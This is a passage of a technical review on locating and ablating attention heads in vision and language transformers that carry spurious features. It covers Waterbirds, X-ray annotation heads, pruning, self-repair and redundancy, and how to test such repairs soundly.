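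The task further weakens the link to irrelevant features. Captions often describe the surroundings, as in "an old woman sits on a bench", so a head that responds to the background can help find the right picture. On Waterbirds, the same head could encode the spurious feature. A search on ordinary captions would tend to keep that head, as causal head gating does when the backgrounds in the fitting data match the labels. The paper includes no search on images where the correlation between background and label is absent or reversed.

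AAT has an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when data is scarce. The researchers also fine-tuned all weights of the Chinese models on the same 1,000 pairs. Even when they chose the best number of training rounds, fine-tuning clearly beat AAT in only one of three models on images from the same collection. On a different collection, AAT was ahead in all three, though by only 0.06 points in one. AAT has less room to overfit because it adjusts so few numbers.

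### Keeping a single head

In an early attempt to repair a model by choosing heads, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023) trained vision transformers normally, then kept only one attention head at test time. They set the other heads' outputs to zero and scaled up the remaining head's output so that the next part of the network received values in the usual range.

The head with the highest accuracy on labelled validation images from the shifted distribution was chosen. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on shifted test data from 83.4% to 85.7%, while accuracy on data like the training set stayed at about 96.5%. These are average accuracies, so they are not comparable with worst-group figures. The 2.3-point gain is also not much larger than the repaired models' standard deviation of 1.6 points.

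The test images were separate from the validation images, but both had the same shift. In practice, people often don't know how the data will change, or have no labelled examples of it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues therefore describe the result as an upper bound on what better ways of choosing heads could achieve. It is an upper bound only for methods that keep one head, since a combination of several might do better.

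### Training heads to use different inputs

Choosing a head works only if at least one head carries the core feature without much of the spurious one. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tried to make this more likely by adding a penalty during training. The penalty uses the gradient of the model's highest class score with respect to each token's input vector, computed separately through each head. This gradient measures how small changes to the vector would affect the score.

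Let g(i, n) be the gradient for token n through head i, scaled to length 1. The similarity of two heads i and j at that token is

c(n, i, j) = g(i, n)·g(j, n)

and the penalty is

L_div = (1/N) Σ_{i≠j} Σₙ c(n, i, j)²

where N is the number of tokens. The model minimises L = L_class + λL_div, where L_class is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If two heads have gradients (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) at a token, their similarity is 0.8 and its square is 0.64. If the second gradient were (0, 1), the penalty for this pair would be zero. The heads may still attend to the same patch, as long as they respond to different directions in its vector. The penalty doesn't need labels for the spurious feature, but without them it can't show which head carries the feature.

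On Waterbirds, the penalty alone raised accuracy on shifted data only from 83.4% to 83.9%. With both the penalty and head selection, accuracy was 88.0% on shifted data and 97.0% on data like the training set. So the penalty helped mainly by making the later choice of a head more effective.

The second test used MNIST-CIFAR, whose images show a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The label is the vehicle. In training, 90% of the images with a 0 show a car and 90% of those with a 1 show a truck. In the test data, the digit gives no information about the vehicle. (The main text describes the correlation as reversed, but the appendix describes the pairs as evenly distributed.)

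An ordinary vision transformer reached 56.9% accuracy on the shifted images, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The penalty or head selection alone raised accuracy to between 62% and 65%, and using both raised it to 70.1%. Most heads trained with the penalty predicted either the digit or the vehicle, while heads trained without it often carried some information about both.

This supports the idea that training can separate features into different heads. But the digit and the vehicle are unusually easy to separate because they occupy different halves of the image and look nothing alike. The larger gain on this dataset may not carry over to photographs where the object and its surroundings are harder to tell apart. The method also requires training the model with the penalty, so it can't repair a finished model on its own.

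### Soft pruning

Removing most heads and retraining the rest of the network changes the model more than any of the repairs above. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Książek, Suszyński and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SAPER. The method was meant to make DINOv2 models more efficient, but it also shows how much a network can adapt when it loses heads.

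They first studied what the heads do. In one analysis, they recorded each head's largest attention weight from the CLS token to any patch for each of 50,000 images, then grouped heads whose values rose and fell together. Heads in early and late layers mostly formed separate groups, but a few late heads behaved like early ones. They also treated each attention map as a network of patches and coloured the patches by how strongly they were linked. Some of these maps showed edges, while others separated the object from the background or marked body parts of a dog.

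SAPER then gives every head a trainable score rᵢ and turns the scores into gates between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = Lap((rᵢ − b)/a)

Lap is the cumulative distribution function of the Laplace distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a is a positive number that sets how sharply it rises. The method chooses the threshold b so that the gates add up to k, the number of heads to keep. A head with a score equal to b gets a gate of 0.5, and one whose score is higher by a gets 0.82. As a shrinks during training, the gates approach 0 or 1, until only the top k heads remain. The method then continues training with those heads, either on the class labels or to imitate the original model.

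The table shows ImageNet accuracy for the 144-head ViT-B when the smaller model learned by imitation.

| Heads kept | 144 | 48 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 84.1 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 77.5 | 73.0 |

With 24 heads, the model lost 3.6 points and needed about 31% less computation per image. In these runs, the weights of the remaining heads stayed fixed while other parts of the network adapted.

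Despite the title, the selection step as described uses only the trained scores and the loss. The attention maps only help to interpret which heads remain. Some of the surviving heads attended mostly to single isolated patches, which someone auditing heads by their attention maps might flag as a defect. Książek and colleagues suggest that such heads may still supply useful information because these models have no register tokens.

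They describe pruning as "a specialization of a general model rather than a repair of a flawed one". Their results fit this description, since they test on ordinary ImageNet and CIFAR-100 images, where no spurious correlation changes between training and testing. Retraining after pruning also carries a risk to robustness that they don't examine. If someone removes the background heads from a Waterbirds model and retrains it on the original training set, the rest of the network can learn to use the background again, because it still predicts the label in that data. The retraining data would need to break the correlation between background and label.

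### Repairs that ignore heads

A much simpler repair is possible with a small dataset in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues freeze the whole network except its last layer, then retrain that layer on such a dataset. The features stay the same, but the classifier learns new weights for them. They found that this matched or beat more complicated methods on standard tests of spurious correlations.

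Retraining the last layer and removing heads can fix different problems. Let b be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let g be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. Suppose one head writes the vector (1.2b, 1.5g), and the classifier adds the two numbers. A waterbird on land gets 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the model wrongly predicts "landbird". A retrained last layer can give the second number zero weight, which raises the score to 1.2 and corrects the prediction. Removing the head would delete the information about the bird along with the background.

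Now suppose two heads write in the same direction, (1.2b, 0) from the bird and (1.5g, 0) from the background. The final state contains only their sum. Waterbirds score 2.7 on water and −0.3 on land, while landbirds score 0.3 on water and −2.7 on land. No threshold separates the two kinds of bird, so retraining the last layer can't separate them either. Removing the background head leaves 1.2 for every waterbird and −1.2 for every landbird. Retraining the last layer could help only if the network also represented the background in another direction, which the layer could use to subtract the background's effect.

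Locating heads can improve on last-layer retraining with the same labels only if different heads encode the bird and the background and the final state mixes the two. The success of last-layer retraining suggests that the final state often represents them separately. Nicolicioiu and colleagues could have tested whether choosing a head was the better use of their labels by also training a new last layer on the labelled images they used to choose it.

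A more practical advantage of switching off heads in CLIP is that the model can still compare images with any text, whereas a retrained last layer works only for a fixed list of classes. Hufe and colleagues chose heads using ImageNet classes, and switching off the same heads improved accuracy on pictures of food and aircraft that contained misleading words. This helps only if the user never needs the removed feature.

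Another approach is to remove the background from the image. In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) grouped patches into object and background without labelled outlines, blacked out the background and kept half of the patches. In relative terms, worst-group accuracy rose by 25.6% on Waterbirds and 82.5% on UrbanCars, but fell by 39.7% on MetaShifts and 70.0% on ImageNet-9. Average accuracy across eight datasets fell from 79.9% to 48.2%.

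The researchers propose a check to run before using the method. Masking should help if the background patches have a higher CLIP similarity than the object to a general description such as "a photo of a bird". The check correctly predicted the direction of the effect on seven of eight datasets, but one of these seven had a worst-group accuracy of zero both before and after masking. Excluding that dataset, the result is six out of seven, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

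Masking does far more damage than blurring text, probably in part because detecting text is easier than finding the object in any photograph without supervision. Masking also deletes context that may be useful. Removing an irrelevant region from the input is therefore not necessarily safer than removing the heads that attend to it.

### A sound test for a head repair

An auditor should choose heads on one set of images, set any thresholds on a second, and measure the final result on a third. Otherwise, trying many heads produces apparent improvements by chance. Suppose ablating any one head changes four of the 133 predictions for waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, and each changed prediction is equally likely to become right or wrong. Ablating a head then has a 1 in 16 chance of correcting all four, which would raise accuracy on this group by 3 points. Among 144 heads, we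 should expect nine to do this, even though none has a real effect on robustness.

The final test also needs sets of random heads as a control, matched to the chosen set in size and in the layers they come from. The auditor should ablate or amplify the random heads in the same way as the chosen ones. If the auditor tunes a threshold or the strength of the intervention for the chosen heads, the random heads should get the same tuning. Using more random sets makes a lucky result less likely. If the chosen heads are no better than random ones, they have a 1 in 6 chance of beating all of five random sets, but a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19.

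Testing a repair on new data with the same kind of shift shows only that it works for that shift. Heads chosen using printed words should also be tested on handwritten ones, as Hufe and colleagues did, and heads chosen using the pasted backgrounds of Waterbirds should be tested on natural photographs. Lin and colleagues found that performance fell on pictures of code only because they tested images unlike those used to choose the heads.

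The results should include accuracy for every group, accuracy on ordinary data, and accuracy on at least one task that needs the removed feature. They should also include a repair that uses the same labels but doesn't target attention heads, such as retraining the last layer. Hufe and colleagues meet most of these conditions but didn't include a control with random heads.

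## Why removing a flagged head may change nothing

An auditor can find a head that attends to an irrelevant feature, switch it off, and see almost no change in the model's predictions. Muhumuza and Kalenzi got this result with chest X-rays. They conclude that the model stores the irrelevant cue in several places, but a model that doesn't use the cue would give the same result. The auditor has more heads to find only if the model uses the cue, since otherwise there is nothing to repair.

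### A head that attends to the corner of X-rays

Hospitals often stamp text on X-rays, such as a patient number or a facility code. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, a classifier can use the stamp to predict disease, and it may fail at a hospital with different stamps. Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for heads that attend to such text in a ViT-Base pretrained on ordinary photographs. On the first X-ray they examined, head 10 in layer 8 gave 34.6% of the CLS token's attention to one patch in the top-left corner, where the text "D CLINO" appeared. The next-highest value among the model's 144 heads was 12.4%.

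They then tested this corner head on 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. They flagged the 123 images in which the head's attention to the corner was more than twice its attention to the centre, where the lungs are. On average, the nine corner patches together got about 15% of the head's attention in the flagged images and 2.5% in the other 77, so the 34.6% is well above the usual level even for a flagged image.

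The ratio averaged 57.5 in the flagged images and 0.77 in the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi defined the two groups by this ratio, so the lack of overlap they stress was guaranteed. Their observation that the grouping stays stable for any cut-off between 2 and 10 is more informative, because it means that few images are borderline.

To find out what attracts the head, they edited the corner. Covering it with flat grey didn't work, because the grey patch stood out and also attracted the head. They then used an inpainting algorithm to fill the corner with texture from the surrounding tissue. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose 1.52-fold in the flagged images and stayed about the same in the others.

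This is good evidence that something in the corner draws the head's attention, but not that the head responds to text specifically. The flagged images had stronger local contrast in the corner, and the grey patch may also have drawn attention because of its contrast. Inpainting removes both the text and the contrast. An auditor could test them separately by replacing the text with a meaningless mark of equal contrast.

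The attention pattern replicates well. The same head favoured the corner in 79% of 200 X-rays from a second collection, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi found similar heads in DeiT-Base and ViT-Large. But these results only measure attention and don't involve any diagnosis.

### Switching the corner head off

For the ablation, Muhumuza and Kalenzi used two classifiers that others had fine-tuned on X-rays. One chooses between four conditions and "no finding", and the other detects pneumonia. They later removed two more heads from the first classifier, head 2 in layer 7 and head 3 in layer 9. The table shows how many predictions changed, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

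| Classifier and heads removed | Changed in flagged images | Changed in other images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes, corner head | 6 of 123 (4.9%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia, corner head | 1 of 123 (0.8%) | 0 of 77 (0%) | 0.435 |
| Five classes, all three heads | 12 of 123 (9.8%) | 9 of 77 (11.7%) | 0.532 |

The last row adds up to 21 images, or 10.5%, but the paper gives 10.0%. The p-values presumably compare changes in the classifier's confidence, because a test on six and four changed predictions would give a p-value of about 0.9.

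Removing the heads changed some predictions, but no more often in images where the corner head attends to the corner than in other images. The inpainting test showed that the corner affects the head's attention, but not that the head's output affects the diagnosis. The test therefore doesn't establish Muhumuza and Kalenzi's claim that the signal can't be weak and that the classifier must store it in more heads than the three they removed.

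The classifier may not use the annotations. The corner head already existed in a model trained on ordinary photographs, so it can't be a shortcut the model learned from X-rays. Fine-tuning could have taught a classifier to use the head's output, but only if the annotations helped to predict the diagnosis in its training data. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that they did but didn't measure the correlation, and without one the annotations would be irrelevant but not spurious.

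They also don't report where the corner head attends in the two classifiers they ablated. It probably still attends to the corner, though the evidence is indirect. After they fine-tuned all 12 layers of the pretrained model on 200 X-rays, 121 of the 123 flagged images (98.4%) were still flagged.

They also suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen the shortcut, because the total number of flagged images rose from 123 to 125. A difference of two images is too small to support this, and the average ratio of corner to centre attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. With so few images and a low learning rate, training may have barely changed the head.

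In another experiment, they updated only the last two layers, and 122 of the 123 images stayed flagged. This was almost guaranteed, because attention in layer 8 doesn't depend on the layers after it. The one image that was no longer flagged must have changed for some other reason, such as a difference in how they processed the images.

The ablation also had little statistical power. For the corner head alone, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 7 percentage points fewer changed predictions in flagged images to 6 points more. Predictions could change twice as often in flagged images without the study detecting it.

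The other two heads add little to the argument. Muhumuza and Kalenzi picked them for their low entropy and say they carry the annotation signal, but never show that these heads attend to annotations. By the paper's distance measure, both attend much closer to the centre of the image than the corner head does. The paper also has no control that removes three random heads, so removing any three heads might change 10% of predictions.

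Muhumuza and Kalenzi did not test whether removing the annotation changes the diagnosis, although they had the inpainted images and the classifiers to do so. They would also have needed to inpaint an equally large area without text, to check that the editing itself doesn't change the diagnosis.

Repeating the test with the corner head switched off would distinguish the possible explanations. Suppose the annotation raises the pneumonia score by 0.8 with the head on. If it still raises the score by 0.8 with the head off, other parts of the model can carry the cue. If the increase falls to 0.1, most of the effect depends on the head. If the annotation instead makes no difference with the head on or off, the classifier doesn't use it on these images.

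### Redundancy and joint ablation

Redundancy can hide a head's role. Suppose heads A and B both respond to the annotation with an output of 1.5, and a later layer passes on the larger of the two. Removing A leaves max(0, 1.5) = 1.5, and removing B gives the same result. Removing both gives 0. An auditor who tests one head at a time would call both irrelevant, although the cue reaches the later layer only through them.

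One copy of the cue can completely hide the loss of another only if a later layer responds just to the stronger signal, levels off above a certain strength, or contributes more when one copy disappears. Two copies alone are not enough, because heads' direct contributions to the residual stream add up. If the later layer also added the two outputs, their total would be 3, and removing either head would halve it.

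Removing a head can also lower the total without changing the predicted class. Suppose the model predicts pneumonia when the total is above 1. If removing one head lowers the total from 3 to 1.5, the model still predicts pneumonia. An auditor should therefore compare scores as well as predicted classes.

Testing every combination of heads is impractical. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, avoid this search by starting from a set of heads S that an auditor already suspects. For every other head u, they compute

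comp(u) = E(u, after removing S) − E(u, with S present)

where E measures how much ablating u changes the model's predicted probabilities. In the example with two heads, ablating B has no effect while A is present but a large effect after A is gone, so B gets a high score. A head that is irrelevant in both cases scores 0. For three suspected heads in a model with 144, this takes 284 runs per input.

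They tested the method on GPT-2 small, using a task where earlier researchers had mapped the redundancy. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowered the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

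When the removed set S was the name movers, the method found the backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one separately gave 0.603, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUROC was about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

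They also tested whether the heads that the method ranks highest do the repairing. After removing the name movers, they held the top eight heads at their normal outputs so they couldn't compensate. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. The method is less reliable elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four types of mechanism, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the amount of repair each head did.

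Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup head can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effect as an irrelevant head while the model is intact. So failing to find an effect of the corner head neither rules out redundancy nor supports it. If inpainting did change the diagnosis, an auditor could remove the corner head and use this method to look for other heads that carry the cue.

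### How much self-repair hides

The backup heads are an example of self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They applied resample ablation to one whole attention layer at a time and measured how the direct contributions of later layers changed.

After a removal in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the score that the top answer had lost. Some of this came from a later attention layer that added more to the answer's score than before. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score and now lowered it less. The model's developers hadn't used dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout can't explain why this model compensates.

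A whole layer is a much larger target than a single head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated heads one at a time in several families of models, using ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's score.

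Part of the effect comes from layer normalisation. Before computing the scores, the model divides the final state by a number S that depends on the state's length. Removing a head usually makes the state shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains gets larger. If no later component reacts, the correct token's score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

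Suppose the score is 15, the head adds 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, rather than −0.5. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, although no other component behaved differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure rough.

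Vision transformers also normalise the final state, so this can happen in an image classifier. But the rescaling multiplies all class scores by the same factor, apart from constant terms. It can make a head's effect on a score look smaller, but it can't change which class has the highest score.

Another cause is erasure, where a later neuron cancels part of what a head writes. If a background head adds −1.5 to the "waterbird" score and a later neuron cancels 70% of it, the net effect is −0.45. Removing the head also ends the cancellation, so the score rises by only 0.45, rather than the 1.5 an auditor would expect from the head's direct contribution alone.

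In this example, the neuron doesn't start compensating after the ablation. It was already opposing the head, and the ablation ends that opposition. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether statements are true. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the effect on the verdict, then varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal. A λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. They describe a later component's contribution to the verdict as

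E(λ) = own + γλ

where own is the part that doesn't depend on the signal and γ is a fixed slope. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, the component contributes −1 normally, +0.5 when the signal is gone and +2 when it is reversed. It looks like a backup that switches on after an ablation, but its response to the signal follows the same rule throughout.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at the half-steps fairly well. A component that switched on suddenly would have deviated from its line. Most of these components are single neurons or directions in the weights, chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth, so the share with negative slopes may be different for other components. In the GPT-2 small task with names, seven of the ten heads that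 could be tested followed a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found. The two studies used different tasks and components and measured the share differently, so an auditor couldn't use either figure to correct results from other models. Both studied language models, and self-repair may be weaker or stronger in image classifiers.

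Self-repair mainly makes diagnosis harder. An auditor can see a head's own contribution more clearly by holding the normalisation fixed during the ablation and by avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the final state the most. But self-repair will still operate when the edited model is used. If other components restore most of a spurious cue's influence after a head is removed, the edit has failed, even if the head's direct effect was large.

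### Heads with several functions and features spread over heads

Removing a head can also seem to do nothing because the head both helps and hurts accuracy, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose a head carries information about both the hospital's stamp and the outline of the heart. Removing it might correct five diagnoses and spoil five others, leaving accuracy the same. Muhumuza and Kalenzi report how many predictions changed, but not how many became correct or wrong, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

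Many heads seem to have several functions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most strongly linked to each head in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads do at least two tasks. This estimate relies on human judgement of which features are related, so the researchers checked one head by ablation. They wrote test data for two of its supposed tasks and removed each head in its layer in turn. Removing this head hurt performance most on both tasks.

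*Successor Heads* (2023) describes a clearer case, a head that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". In other contexts, the same head promotes the acronym of a phrase or repeats an earlier word. If an auditor ablates such a head and performance falls, the auditor can't tell from that result which function the task needed. Kadem and Zheng add that the problem seems to get worse in larger models, whose heads have more functions.

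Conversely, one function can be spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers into simpler learned units, each of which reads and writes one kind of information. About 25% of these units were spread across more than one head. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) notes that many heads often seem to do the same thing on some inputs, and raises the question of whether researchers should treat them as a single unit.

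Both problems can occur together. For example, one head could handle stamps, another could handle heart outlines, and each could supply half of the information about lung texture. Removing the first head would stop the model from using stamps but would also halve the texture information, so no choice of whole heads would remove only the use of stamps.

### Locating a feature and changing the model

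Knowing where a model carries information may be little help in deciding where to change the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this for facts in language models. The study located facts with causal tracing, which adds noise to the words for a fact's subject and then restores internal states one by one to see which bring back the right answer. It then edited facts at different layers and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had shown a strong effect.

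The tracing results mostly didn't predict how well an edit would work. They explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained. The relationship was strongest for an editing task that resembled the tracing experiment because it also used the noised subject as input.

Tracing identifies the states that can restore an answer in the existing model, but it doesn't test which edits would change that answer. An edit succeeds if the changed weights produce a new answer, and editing a later layer can do that regardless of where the model stored the old one. In the Waterbirds experiments of Yeo and colleagues, amplifying the heads that carry information about the bird also helped more than ablating the heads responsible for the errors.

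The result may not fully apply to heads and spurious features, since it concerns layers and facts. Location also matters more when switching off a head than when rewriting a fact, because switching off a head can only remove information that passes through it.

### Is the head the right unit?

An auditor could instead study the input tokens. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) delete one patch at a time from a vision transformer's input and measure how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. A transformer can process any number of patches, so they don't need to fill the gap with grey or invented texture, which could itself affect the prediction.

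They use two scores to compare the influence of patches inside and outside a box drawn around the object. The first divides the largest influence outside the box by the largest influence inside it. If deleting a watermark patch lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.7, and deleting the most important object patch lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, the score is 0.2/0.1 = 2. The second compares the average influences.

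*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* reports the first score for three models with the same architecture, using ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly. The score averaged 0.64 for a model trained on labels, and 0.35 and 0.68 for two models pretrained without labels. In some pictures, a high score indicated reliance on a watermark, but scores were also high for classes such as "ping-pong ball" and "space bar", where the object is tiny and its surroundings are a reasonable clue. The score therefore measures reliance on anything outside the box, whether or not it is spurious.

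If a lake covers 80 patches, deleting one may also change nothing, because the others still show the lake. For the X-rays, an auditor could delete all the corner patches together and compare the diagnoses, which would test directly whether the classifier uses the corner. This wouldn't show how the information reaches the prediction, but a hospital that only wants to stop the classifier from using the stamp may not need to know.

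Sparse features are a finer unit than heads. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) finds them with sparse autoencoders, similar to the small encoders that helped to find CLIP's text heads. The paper applies the autoencoders to the residual stream, so a feature can combine information from several heads. For example, many pictures in the ImageNet class "freight car" show graffiti, and the researchers found a graffiti feature that contributed to the model's prediction.

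They removed one such feature for each of seven classes known to have spurious correlations. They then measured how well the model's scores distinguish pictures of the real object from pictures with only the spurious feature, such as graffiti without a freight car. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix reached a higher AUC of 0.917, but it analyses all training images of a class, whereas the researchers chose each feature from a single picture.

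This repair is promising, but the comparison leaves out heads and random features, so it doesn't show that features are better targets than heads. A person also had to recognise which feature was spurious. The autoencoders lose some information, and the researchers accepted any that left less than 15% of the variation unexplained. Because the method skips over the attention layers, it shows that the graffiti affects the prediction but not which heads moved that information through the network.

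A circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour, can include the backups that tests of single heads miss. Gong and colleagues tested whether a circuit responds to losing the name movers in the same way as the full model does. The two responses differed by 0.47 for the main circuit, by 0.24 after they added the eight heads their method had found, and by 0.50 after they added random heads instead. For a spurious feature, an auditor could use a more complete circuit to find the other heads to remove, but removing more heads would also put more of their useful functions at risk.

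Heads do have advantages as a unit of analysis. They are fixed parts of the model, so an auditor can study them without training another network or deciding how many features to look for. They are also the only components that move information between tokens, so they are a natural place to stop a corner stamp or an actor's name from reaching the prediction.

Some functions are also concentrated in single heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* notes that a single head usually implements induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting what followed it. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that other components don't seem to compensate for the loss of these heads. Models relied much less on misleading words when Hufe and colleagues switched off the heads that read text in CLIP, and when Eshuijs and colleagues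 switched off the heads that read actors' names in GPT-2. Both groups had first shown that the words changed the model's predictions, a step missing from the X-ray study.
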